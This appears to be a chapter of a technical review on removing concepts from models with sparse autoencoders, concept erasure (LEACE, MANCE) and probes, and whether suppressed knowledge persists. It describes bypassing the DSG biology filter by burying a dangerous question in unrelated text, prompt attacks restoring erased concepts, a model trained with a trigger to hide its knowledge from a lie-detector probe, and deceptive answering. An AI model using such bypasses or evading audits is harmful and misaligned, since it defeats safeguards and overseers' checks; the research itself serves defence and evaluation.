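The first substantial attempt to unlearn dangerous knowledge with SAE features gave fairly discouraging results. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested two small Gemma models on WMDP-Bio, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Because a model can get 25% of these right by guessing, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, which left 172 for the older model, Gemma 2B.

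One question asked what it means that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The correct option, A, is about selective pressure from human activities. A feature for evolution and selective pressure was active mainly on that option's words. Farrell and colleagues set this feature to a range of values and recorded the model's answer at each one.

| Value of the feature | Answer |
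|---|---|
| 0 | A, with probability above 0.99 |
| −5 | Almost unchanged |
| −10 to −15 | A becomes less likely and C more likely |
| About −20 | C, with probability above 0.99 |

Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect. The model changed its answer only when the researchers set the feature to about −2 times its highest normal activity, which was 10.88. Scores on unrelated exam questions held steady even at −30, so the change didn't come from general damage to the model. Suppressing randomly chosen features had no effect in some cases and did widespread harm in others.

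Still, the model was almost certain of C, whereas a model that knew nothing about bats and antibiotics should spread its probability over the four options. Similarly, the exemplar model confidently classified the sparrow as a bat when its feathers and beak were set to 0. The results from reordering the options are less clear, because the model now got 5 of the 24 orderings right, close to the 6 expected from guessing. Farrell and colleagues say that an intervention might destroy knowledge or replace it with different information, and that it isn't yet clear to them which is easier or more desirable.

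They then suppressed 10, 20 or 50 features at once in the newer Gemma 2 2B and compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which changes the weights so that dangerous text produces altered activations. Both methods could lower the biology score by similar amounts. The SAE method worsened the model's answers to unrelated exam questions more than RMU did, but apparently worsened its prediction of ordinary text less.

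Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the features' directions mattered. They still used the chosen features to detect biology, but pushed the activation along a random feature's direction. In Gemma 2 2B, this caused much less unlearning and did more harm to ordinary text prediction. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well as the features' own. In that model, the SAE may have served only to detect biology, and any large enough disturbance may then have spoiled the answer.

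### Suppressing features only when the topic comes up

Later methods made the detector explicit. Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), from Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, first ranks features by their average squared activity on dangerous text divided by the same average on ordinary text. From those with the highest ratios, it picks the features most active on the dangerous text, usually 10 to 20. For each new input, it then calculates

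ρ = tokens on which any chosen feature is active / all tokens

If ρ is above a threshold, DSG sets all the chosen features to a large negative value, typically between −100 and −500, on every token. Otherwise it leaves the input unchanged. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B, scored only on questions that the original model always answered correctly.

| Method | Dangerous biology | Unrelated questions |
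|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 100% | 100% |
| Farrell and colleagues' method | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| DSG | 29.6% | 99.3% |

DSG brings the model's score close to guessing while barely lowering its scores on the unrelated questions. However, those questions were about history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so a filter that blocked every question about biology, including how vaccines work, could get much the same scores. Muhamed and colleagues also chose 20 features just by searching the features' written descriptions for "Biology", and this still beat RMU. That is an impressive result for the descriptions, but a filter built this way seems likely to block a lot of harmless biology too.

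The formula also suggests a way around the filter. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. A dangerous question of 50 tokens, 20 of which activate the chosen features, has a ρ of 0.4, so DSG suppresses those features. If someone puts the same question inside 450 tokens of unrelated text, ρ falls to 0.04 and the model answers with its knowledge intact.

On a different task, unlearning a collection of news articles, DSG cut the model's score on questions about the articles by 98.5% but reduced a measure of word-for-word reproduction by only 44.2%. Some of the remaining reproduction could be chance, since even a model that had never seen an article would reproduce some of its words. Muhamed and colleagues warn that traces of the targeted knowledge might persist.

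Several other methods try to choose features more carefully or suppress them more gently. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) rejects features that are often active on biology texts the model should still handle. This protects ordinary biology knowledge better than comparing with encyclopaedia articles does. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025), the most fluent results usually came from reducing each activation only to the extent that its strength was characteristic of the target concept. SCALPEL, the method in *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026), trains an SAE to find features that stay active across different versions of the target text but are weak on background text. It was competitive with other unlearning methods across three model families.

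Another approach is to change the weights, so that removal doesn't depend on extra code. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) uses SAE features to choose which directions training should affect, and CRISP and PISCES also use features to guide permanent changes.

### Where zeroing works

Zero ablation is sometimes effective. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied tasks that a model has to learn from its prompt. In one, the prompt teaches arbitrary labels for pairs of words, such as the label "find" for the pair "produce" and "smell". The model then has to give the label for a pair that appears in a list with distracting words. Other tasks involved copying a sequence, completing rules about made-up categories, and translating words.

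The researchers identified features that were active just before the answer on at least 90% of a task's examples. They set all these features to zero at that one position in Gemma 2 2B and kept the SAE's error unchanged. They repeated this with three SAEs, which differ in how training keeps the number of active features small. They used only examples the original model answered correctly, so its accuracy was 100%. The table shows accuracy after ablation, with the number of ablated features in brackets.

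| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence | 95.7% (5) | 65.1% (5) | 64.3% (4) |
| Labelling words | 76.5% (25) | 18.4% (9) | 19.9% (14) |
| Completing rules | 71.3% (78) | 47.1% (22) | 17.9% (20) |
| Translating words | 89.9% (27) | 72.9% (14) | 66.0% (16) |

When Hoang and colleagues ablated nine chosen features, accuracy at labelling words fell from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine random features that were about as active left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Across the whole table, average accuracy after ablating random features ranged from 92.1% to 98.7%, so the chosen features mattered to the tasks.

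The three columns describe the same layer of the same model. The TopK result suggests that the ReLU search missed features that matter. Someone who had only the ReLU SAE would find that removing 25 features left most of the ability to label words, and might conclude instead that the model stores this ability redundantly.

These are among the strongest results for the test of use, since the model stops doing something it could do before. They are weaker evidence that the model lost only that ability. The TopK feature sets for copying and labelling share 40% of their combined features, so ablating either set probably damages both tasks. Hoang and colleagues also found that ablating the same feature often pushes the model's output in different directions in different contexts. A feature's description therefore doesn't reliably predict what suppressing it will do.

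The bat experiment zeroed one feature in one question, while these experiments zeroed several features at once, immediately before the answer. Their results therefore don't show that operations such as copying are easier to remove than facts about biology. A fair comparison would zero a whole set of biology features at that same position. Refusal is also hard to test by zeroing single features, because several features carry overlapping information about it.

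Ablation seems well suited to the more modest goal of removing a misleading cue. SHIFT, one of the SAE tests in SAEBench by Adam Karvonen and others, starts with a classifier trained on biased data. For example, if all the professors in the data are men and all the nurses are women, a classifier meant to detect professions may detect sex instead. A human or a language model picks out the features that have nothing to do with the task, and the experimenter ablates them. If the classifier then recognises female professors and male nurses, it has stopped relying on sex. A companion test checks whether ablating the features for one concept affects the classifiers for similar concepts.

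Ablation in these tests removes the cue's influence on an existing classifier, which may be the result that matters most for a biased hiring tool. But features that nobody ablated may still carry information about sex, and a new classifier trained on the edited activations might learn to use it.

### Objects that stay in the picture

Image generators make it easy to see whether a concept remains after its features are suppressed. Most of them are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture, guided by a text prompt. Inside the model, each patch of the picture has its own activation, so an SAE can show where a feature is active.

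*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) combines a readability test with a production test. It selects a small set of SAE features for an object, such as a horse, in the image generator SDXL-Turbo. It then looks for the weakest negative setting of those features at which a probe, trained on activations from the same layer, detects the object in at most 5% of the patches where it did before. Baker tested this on 20 objects, each in 50 artistic styles.

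After suppression, a separate image classifier still recognised the object in about 32% of the pictures. The method was selective, since the classifier recognised other objects correctly 99% of the time. Baker notes that later parts of the generator, or the text prompt, can restore the object after the layer where the probe checked for it. An older method, SAeUron, chose its features and settings by generating trial pictures. This left the object recognisable in only about 6% of pictures, but the selection took roughly 9,000 times as much computation.

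The probe may also have been a weak test, since ESSI adjusts the suppression until that particular probe fails. Suppose patches with a horse have a value of 2 along some direction, patches without one have a value of 0, and the probe classifies anything above 1 as a horse. A negative setting that moves the horse patches to −3 makes this probe miss every horse. But a new probe that classifies anything below −1 as a horse would be right every time. The gap between the two groups has also grown from 2 to 3, so pushing a feature below zero only where it is active can make a concept *easier* to detect.

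Large negative settings can also spoil the picture. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) examined four SAE-based methods in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*. With typical settings, between 19% and 84% of the edited activation values fell outside the range that the generator normally produces. An automated judge found visible defects in 43% to 61% of the resulting pictures, compared with 1% to 2% of ordinary ones. Tests that rely on a classifier will count a picture as successful unlearning even if the classifier finds no horse only because the picture is a grey smear.

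Cassano and colleagues suggest using the SAE only to find the object. Their method replaces each patch where the horse features are active with a patch from elsewhere in the same picture. Defects fell to between 8% and 23%, while removal stayed about as effective for three of the four methods and improved for the fourth. When human judges had a preference, they chose patch replacement over one of the older methods 95.5% of the time.

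For this to work, the researchers also had to replace the neighbouring patches. When they didn't, removal with SAeUron's features fell from 85% to 49%, apparently because information about an object spreads into the patches around it. The SAE had found the right features, but the surrounding patches still held enough information for the model to draw the object.

Other researchers have tried to separate the parts of a visual concept more cleanly. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) trains SAEs so that different objects share fewer features. *CoreUnlearn* (Zhao, Zhang and Yin, 2026) compares the generator's prediction for an object's name with its prediction for an empty prompt, and splits the difference into four components without using SAE features. One component changes with the text but not with the starting noise. The method adjusts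 the generator's weights to move this component away from its original value while keeping the other three close to theirs.

A classifier recognised the target objects in 90.5% of pictures before this training and 9.4% afterwards. For other objects, accuracy fell only from 90.5% to 87.8%. However, Zhao and colleagues make the smallest change they can, and stop the training once the important component has moved by 3% of the size of the whole difference. They also judge success from the finished pictures. A small change that redirects the drawing process could produce these scores even if most of the model's representation of the object remains.

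### Bringing suppressed concepts back

*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) argues for testing removal by trying to restore features inside the model, because output tests can't distinguish deleted features from suppressed ones. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows how this can work in networks small enough to understand fully. These networks compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then try to reconstruct the list.

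In some of these networks, two features, A and B, share one number x, which A raises and B lowers. Suppose the network's output for B is −x + b, or 0 if this is negative, where b is a constant called the bias. If B is present, x is −1, and with b = 0 the output is 1, which is correct. If training lowers b to −1, the output becomes 0 and B seems to have vanished, but x is still −1. Restoring b to 0 immediately returns the output to 1. Deleting x would remove B permanently, but it would also remove A.

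Prompts alone can bring back suppressed concepts in full-sized image generators. Cassano and colleagues searched for five extra tokens that would make a generator draw a suppressed object. SAeUron kept the object out of 84% of pictures before this attack and 34% after it. SAEmnesia, a related method whose SAE is trained to give each concept its own feature, fell from 98% to 58%. Patch replacement did no better overall, falling from 85% to 28% with SAeUron's features and from 91% to 56% with SAEmnesia's. The attacks changed no weights, so the generators must have kept what they needed to draw the objects.

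Muhamed and colleagues tested whether DSG would withstand further training on the biology questions themselves. When DSG was active only during testing, the model's score gradually rose. When it was also active during training, the score stayed near chance until about the seventh of ten passes through the questions. For the model that had first undergone RMU, the score stayed near chance throughout with DSG active during testing. Some of the recovery may have been new learning, because the training material contained the answers.

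Muhamed and colleagues assume that attackers can access the model only through a company's interface. If so, suppressing a concept can keep them from accessing it even if the model still has it. But someone who has the weights can run the model without DSG.

### Which results show removal?

Suppressing the French feature stopped the model from producing French but left its comprehension intact, which makes this the clearest case of suppression changing only what a model says. The drop in Claude's comments about being tested also shows only that it mentioned testing less. Misbehaviour rose at the same time, which is evidence that suppression affected something the model was using, though some of its awareness of being tested could have survived.

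The best evidence of removal comes from the experiments on tasks learned in a prompt and on the classifiers in SHIFT. In both cases, the removal is limited to a particular use, since the first experiment disrupts a task at one position in the text and the second stops one classifier from relying on one cue.

The biology results fall in between. Both Farrell and colleagues' method and DSG make a model fail questions it used to answer, which goes further than making it refuse to discuss a topic. But neither method changes the weights, and a confident wrong answer is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. If its filter recognises the dangerous questions, DSG may be good enough for a company that keeps its weights private.

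ESSI is harder to classify because the probe could barely detect the object at the layer Baker checked, but about a third of the final images still contained it.

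## If no probe can read the concept, is it gone?

ESSI's suppression only had to stop one particular probe from reading the concept. Concept erasure is stricter because it requires editing activations so that no classifier of a given kind can read the concept from them, even one trained after the edit. For the simplest kind of classifier, an edit can be proven to meet this standard.

### Projecting out gender

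*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) traces concept erasure to attempts to remove gender from word vectors. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and others projected out a single gender direction. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found in 2019 that gender could still be recovered from a word's neighbours. For example, "nurse" could have no component along the gender direction and still lie close to "receptionist" and "hairdresser", so a classifier could guess the stereotype from the words nearby.

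Iterative nullspace projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and others introduced in 2020, trains a linear probe for a concept such as gender, projects out the direction the probe uses, and trains a new probe on what is left. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) explains that the method repeats these steps until a linear classifier can no longer predict the concept.

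*LEACE* (2023) reports an attempt to remove 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one layer of BERT, an early language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, but a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. The paper's own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), deleted only 17 dimensions.

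### Why linear probes fail when the averages match

LEACE is based on a theorem about linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates and add a constant. If all the weights are zero, the probe gives the same answer for every activation, such as "30% likely to be about a bird". According to the theorem, the best constant answer achieves the lowest average loss possible for a linear probe if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Activations that meet this condition "linearly guard" the concept.

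The theorem covers every convex loss, including the ones researchers normally use to train probes. With a convex loss, replacing several predictions with their average never increases the average loss. Because the probe is linear, its average prediction for texts about birds equals its prediction for the mean bird activation, and the same holds for the other texts. If the two means are equal, the two average predictions are also equal, so giving that prediction for every text does at least as well as the probe.

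Now suppose that the means differ. Let p be the share of texts about birds, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean activations for birds and for everything else. Starting from the best constant answer, we give the probe a small set of weights w. With the usual logistic loss, the average loss changes by approximately

−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)·w

If w points from μ₀ towards μ₁, this is negative, so the probe now beats the constant. Linear probes therefore fail only if the means are equal.

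Many edits would make the means equal. LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the activations. W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions in which the class means then differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a concept with two classes, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

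where δ = μ₁ − μ₀ and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Like ordinary projection, LEACE moves each activation along δ, but it uses the correlations between coordinates to decide how far.

Suppose z is 1 for texts about birds and −1 for an equal number of other texts, and n is an unrelated feature, such as the text's length, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A model stores these as the activation (z + n, n), so δ = (2, 0). Projecting out that direction gives (0, n), which removes both z and the length from the first coordinate. LEACE gives (n, n). In effect, it uses the second coordinate to find how much of the first is length, and removes only the rest. The average squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for projection.

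In biographies encoded by BERT, LEACE reduced the accuracy of linear probes for gender to chance. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### Equal prototypes, separable examples

The theorem may be linked to theories of human concepts, though this is an inference that the paper does not make. If a prototype is the average member of a category, equalising the class means removes the difference between the prototypes, but it doesn't necessarily make individual examples harder to tell apart.

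Suppose the members of a category have activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the non-members have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both means are (0, 0), so LEACE would leave these activations unchanged. A trained linear probe gives every point a 50% chance of being a member. Comparing a point with the two prototypes doesn't identify members either, because the prototypes are in the same place.

A nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new point the label of the closest stored example, can still identify members. It correctly labels a new activation at (0.9, 1.2) as a member because the closest stored example is (1, 1). Medin and Schaffer's exemplar model works too, as it did in the task with white and black objects, which has the same structure. A nonlinear probe could also separate the two groups by multiplying the coordinates, which gives 1 for every member and −1 for every non-member.

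The theorem is about loss rather than accuracy. A line drawn by hand to count only (1, 1) as a member would classify three of the four points correctly, but its average loss would be no lower than the loss from always predicting 50%. So activations can linearly guard a concept even if some linear rule classifies more than half of the examples correctly.

Real networks also keep nonlinear information after LEACE. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, erased attributes such as smiling from four image models' representations of celebrity faces. They measured the probability that a probe ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it. A probe that guesses would score 0.5.

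| Probe after LEACE | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the faces used to fit LEACE | 0.50 |
| New linear probe, tested on new faces | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| New nonlinear probe, tested on new faces | 0.86 to 0.90 |

The score of exactly 0.50 follows from the theorem, so an auditor can't learn anything from it about new data. New linear probes do slightly better than chance because LEACE estimates the means from a sample. The nonlinear probes show that most of the information is still there.

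### Erasing what nonlinear probes can read

Blocking one kind of nonlinear probe doesn't necessarily block others. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) could prevent specific nonlinear classifiers from predicting a concept, but this didn't stop different nonlinear classifiers from predicting it.

Obliviator, the method in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), instead trains an encoder to rewrite activations so that they depend as little as possible on the concept. The encoder can lose other useful information if it is trained too little, but training it too much before erasure begins can make the concept harder to remove. The rewritten activations may also have a different number of dimensions, so researchers can't always put them back into the model.

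Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, start from the idea that natural inputs produce activations in only a small, structured region of the available space. An edit that moves an activation out of this region is more likely to damage other concepts. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Train a nonlinear probe for the concept and find the direction that would most change its answer for a given activation.
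2. Find the nearest activations from natural inputs, and keep only the part of that direction along which these neighbours vary.
3. Remove some of the activation's component along the resulting direction, moving it by no more than a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

MANCE trains a new probe after every eight rounds, which may find information that the old one missed. An extended version, MANCE++, begins with LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. In the example with four points, the coordinates rise together for members, while for non-members one rises as the other falls. Those two directions span the whole plane, so removing them would delete everything. In a language model with thousands of dimensions, removing two loses little.

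Avitan and colleagues tested 119 settings. Thirty-nine paired one of 13 language models with one of three concepts: gender, safety or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The other 80 paired one of 40 facial attributes with one of two sets of other attributes to preserve. After each edit, they trained a new nonlinear probe and measured leakage as how many percentage points more accurate it was than always guessing the majority class. They also measured how much accuracy fell on information they wanted to keep, such as a person's profession when erasing gender. The table shows the results for the 39 language-model settings, with that loss limited to 1 or 3 points.

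| Method | Leakage, loss up to 1 point | Settings at chance | Leakage, loss up to 3 points | Settings at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 | 18.6 | 5 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 14.1 | 7 | 13.8 | 7 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 | 4.0 | 13 |
| MANCE++ without steps 2 and 3 | 5.7 | 7 | 9.8 | 11 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 | 0.0 | 32 |

After LEACE, new probes still scored 18 to 19 points above chance on average. Linear methods were already enough for sycophancy, so leakage for gender and safety must have been above that average. MANCE++ brought the average close to zero. Leakage was much higher when Avitan and colleagues let the edits move freely through the whole space, so restricting their movement seems to matter.

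The averages exclude any setting in which a method exceeded the permitted loss. MANCE++ did so in six settings at the 1-point limit and two at the 3-point limit. Gender was the hardest concept to remove because it is strongly correlated with profession. MANCE++ reduced probe accuracy for gender to chance in three of the 13 models when profession accuracy was allowed to fall by 1 point, and in 12 when it was allowed to fall by 5. Obliviator did not do so in any model at either limit.

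These results are much better than LEACE's, but they don't prove that the concept is unreadable. The main test uses a small network with 128 hidden units, similar to the probes that MANCE trains against, and Ravfogel and colleagues' results are a reason to try other kinds of probe. For faces, leakage can also look small because it is measured as accuracy above the majority guess. If only 5% of faces in a collection are bald, always answering "not bald" is right 95% of the time, so even a perfect probe scores 5 points more.

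### When the concept overlaps with what must stay

Avitan and colleagues tried to edit each facial attribute while preserving either the five attributes most correlated with it or the five least correlated. The attributes most correlated with being male include wearing lipstick (an absolute correlation of about 0.80), wearing heavy makeup and having no beard. The table shows how many of the 40 attributes each method could edit without exceeding the permitted loss.

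| Attributes to preserve | Permitted loss | MANCE++ | Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least correlated | 1 point | 39 | 15 |
| Least correlated | 3 points | 40 | 29 |
| Most correlated | 1 point | 19 | 2 |
| Most correlated | 3 points | 34 | 15 |

A better method can't fully solve this problem. Suppose half of the photos show men, and 90% of the women and 10% of the men wear lipstick, a correlation of 0.8. If an edit removes all information about sex, any probe for lipstick on the edited activations must predict "yes" equally often for men and women. If it predicts "yes" for half of each group, it is wrong for at least 40% of the women, because 90% of them wear lipstick, and at least 40% of the men, because only 10% do. Its accuracy is then at most 60%, and predicting "yes" more or less often doesn't raise this limit.

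If probes for lipstick still work nearly as well as before, sex must be readable too, at least by a probe that first predicts lipstick and then predicts sex from that. A report of no leakage for such a pair would mean the probe for sex was too weak.

He and colleagues prove a related result for linear probes. When a concept is correlated with a task, no edit can make the concept's class means equal both overall and within each answer to the task while keeping any linear information about the task. They tested this with 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

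Suppose a score is 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for everyone else. It averages 0.88 for patients with tubes and 0.11 for those without. LEACE has to make these averages equal. If it does so by lowering every score in the tube group by 0.77, a patient with a collapsed lung scores 0.23 with a tube and 1 without. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can then tell from the score whether the patient has a tube. The lower scores also make treated collapsed lungs harder to detect.

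Both problems appeared in the X-rays. On the ranking measure used for the faces, LEACE lowered the score of a linear probe for collapsed lungs from 0.91 to 0.73. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe for tubes still scored 0.77, down from 0.87. He and colleagues then equalised the means separately within each diagnosis. This raised the lung probe's score to 0.87, while the score for tubes within a diagnosis stayed at 0.77. However, this method deliberately leaves it possible to guess the treatment from the diagnosis.

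The same reasoning may explain a result in *LEACE*. After the method removed gender from the biographies, the typical gap in how often the profession classifier recognised men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. Even when the averages for all men and all women are equal, they can still differ within a profession such as nursing.

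### Is harmless erasure impossible?

*Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that erasing harmful concepts without damaging benign abilities is feasible in linear settings but infeasible in the general nonlinear setting. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), states this as a theorem.

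The theorem applies when the activations have finite variance and carry some information about the concept. An edit can be any function of the activation whose output is statistically independent of the concept. Damage is the average squared distance between the original and edited activations. According to the theorem, any such edit does more damage than replacing every activation with the overall mean, unless the edit gives the same output for every activation. Perfectly erasing "nerve gas" would then require erasing all other information as well.

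The example with four points shows that the theorem as stated in 2025 is false. Keeping the first coordinate and setting the second to zero turns both classes into the same pair of points, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the edited points carry no information about class membership. The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for replacing every point with the mean, (0, 0). The theorem's proof assumes that an edited activation independent of the concept is constant within each class, but here it takes two values in each.

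A weaker conclusion is correct, that perfect erasure limits how much information an edited activation can keep about the original. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* proves that it can keep at most H(X|A) bits, the uncertainty about the original activation X that remains once the concept A is known. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible activations, that they outnumber the concept's values, that each occurs with only one of those values, and that the edit depends only on the activation. The four points carry two bits, and someone who knows whether a point is a member still has to choose between two points, so the limit is one bit. Keeping the first coordinate reaches this limit, but in other cases it may be unreachable.

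In practice, researchers have only a sample of activations and don't know the process that produced them. *LEACE* conjectures that without detailed knowledge of this process, no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier and leave the rest of the activation intact. In the worst case, the activations could carry the concept in encrypted form. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives a more optimistic result, using a network that compresses an activation and then rebuilds it from the compressed version and the concept's label. Because the label is supplied, the compressed version doesn't need to contain the concept. Under the paper's assumptions, erasure is perfect if the rebuilding is perfect and the compressed version is independent of the concept.

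Yang and colleagues also propose a practical method that doesn't depend on the theorem. They train a model to write down any harmful concepts in a request before it answers, which is meant to concentrate harmfulness in a few directions that linear methods can erase. They report strong performance on mathematics and coding, and far fewer successful jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

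Even a perfect erasure removes a concept only from the edited activations. In the example, the first coordinate alone carries no information about membership, but the two coordinates together determine it. If another part of the network still has the second coordinate, later layers could combine the two to recover membership.

### Features that a probe reads and the model ignores

If the probes were powerful enough, passing the readability test would also show that the model can't use the concept. *LEACE* argues that a model's output can't depend on information that is absent from its activations, so if no probe at least as capable as the rest of the model can find a concept in them, the model can't use it. The probe in the MANCE experiments has two layers, while a language model edited at its middle layer may have 20 or more layers left, and those layers could use information that the probe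 can't find.

Models sometimes rely heavily on information that probes *can* find. In another experiment in *LEACE*, the researchers erased part-of-speech information before every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's average error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. But the layer where probes read a concept best can differ from the layer where the model relies on it most. In BERT, erasing part-of-speech information from a single layer did the most damage at layer 11, although linear probes read it best in earlier layers.

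A probe can also rely mainly on features that have little effect on the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False", and studied a probe for truth in the model. They ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

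They then ablated different sets of features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Features ablated | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% to 27%, depending on the number of features |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The features that ranked high only for the probe had the largest effect on the probe's reading. Someone could therefore ablate them until the probe failed, and so pass the readability test, while leaving most of what drives the model's answers in place. The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Ablating the shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only features. These results don't justify saying that the model ignores the probe's features altogether.

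Ablating the shared features also did not make the model honest. In a test with 800 statements, ablation changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". The features had pushed the model towards answering "True". This shows that they affect the output, but it does not show that they are the model's concept of truth.

### Reading knowledge after unlearning

A probe for one concept can't easily show whether a model still knows thousands of facts about biology. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the Concealed Information Test, a police technique. Investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and check whether the suspect reacts to it more strongly. Dingeto's version gives a model a multiple-choice question and records the model's activation at the end of each option. It uses questions the model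 answers correctly to find the average difference between activations for the correct option and the wrong ones. For a new question, it picks the option whose activation lies furthest in that direction.

When Dingeto instructed eight models to hide answers they knew, the readout found the correct option 70% to 87% of the time. On a model that answered properly only when given a password, it was right 93% of the time. Chance is 25%, and on questions that a model doesn't know, the readout is usually right about 30% to 40% of the time.

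Some unlearning methods gave a very different result. The table shows the readout for two of them, RMU and Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which trains a model not to give the answers it should forget.

| Model and method | Before | After | Questions the model never knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, RMU | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NPO | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
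| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 0.91 | 0.46 | Not given |
| Zephyr 7B, NPO | 0.91 | 0.51 | Not given |

In Gemma and Qwen, the readout fell to about the level for unknown questions, so these models passed a readability test that the deceptive models failed. In Zephyr, the readout fell only partway after NPO. The readout can also fall for subjects that weren't targeted. When Dingeto used RMU to remove only cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma, it fell from 0.91 to 0.68 for biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 for chemistry.

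These results are stronger evidence of removal than wrong answers alone, but the knowledge could still be in the weights. Because RMU alters activations, it may have disrupted the signal that the readout uses without deleting the facts. Dingeto accepts that a little further training can restore some unlearned knowledge.

The readout can also miss knowledge for technical reasons. In Gemma 3, a few coordinates are so large that they obscure the rest. The readout scored 0.389 on answers withheld from the model's output, but 0.735 after Dingeto put all the coordinates on the same scale. An auditor who used only the original version might have concluded that the model contained little information about the answers.

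Dingeto also trained a model to defeat the test. The model answered questions well when given a trigger and badly otherwise, and its training rewarded activations that hid which option was correct. Without the trigger, the readout fell to the level for unknown questions, but the model still scored 0.71 when given the trigger.

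## Can later layers restore what was suppressed earlier?

A probe trained on the edited layer's activations can only show what those activations contain. Later layers can still bring the model's answer back towards what it would have been without the edit, an effect researchers call self-repair. This happens within a single forward pass, without further training.

Self-repair is possible because each layer adds its output to the residual stream and later layers read the total. Suppose the model's score for the word "bird" is 4, with 3 coming from layer 10 and 1 from layer 12. If someone ablates layer 10 and nothing else changes, the score falls to 1. But layers 11 and 12 now read a different stream, so their outputs can change. If layer 11 starts to contribute 2, the score falls only to 3, even though the ablation removed all of layer 10's contribution.

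### Backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues found the first known case in GPT-2 small (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). They gave the model unfinished sentences containing two names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". On average, the model's score for the right name was 3.56 higher than for the wrong one. Three attention heads, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, did most of the last step, copying the right name to the output.

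The researchers then replaced the output of all three heads with averages from sentences that contained three unrelated names. The gap between the two scores shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Of the eight strongest backup heads, four had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation. Two had copied both names about equally, and the last two had mostly copied the wrong one.

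Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause of self-repair. Dropout is a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, which favors networks with backup components. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that self-repair can occur without it. The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, to test a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model trained without dropout. When they ablated one layer's attention heads, a later layer's heads often contributed more to the right answer. They named this effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

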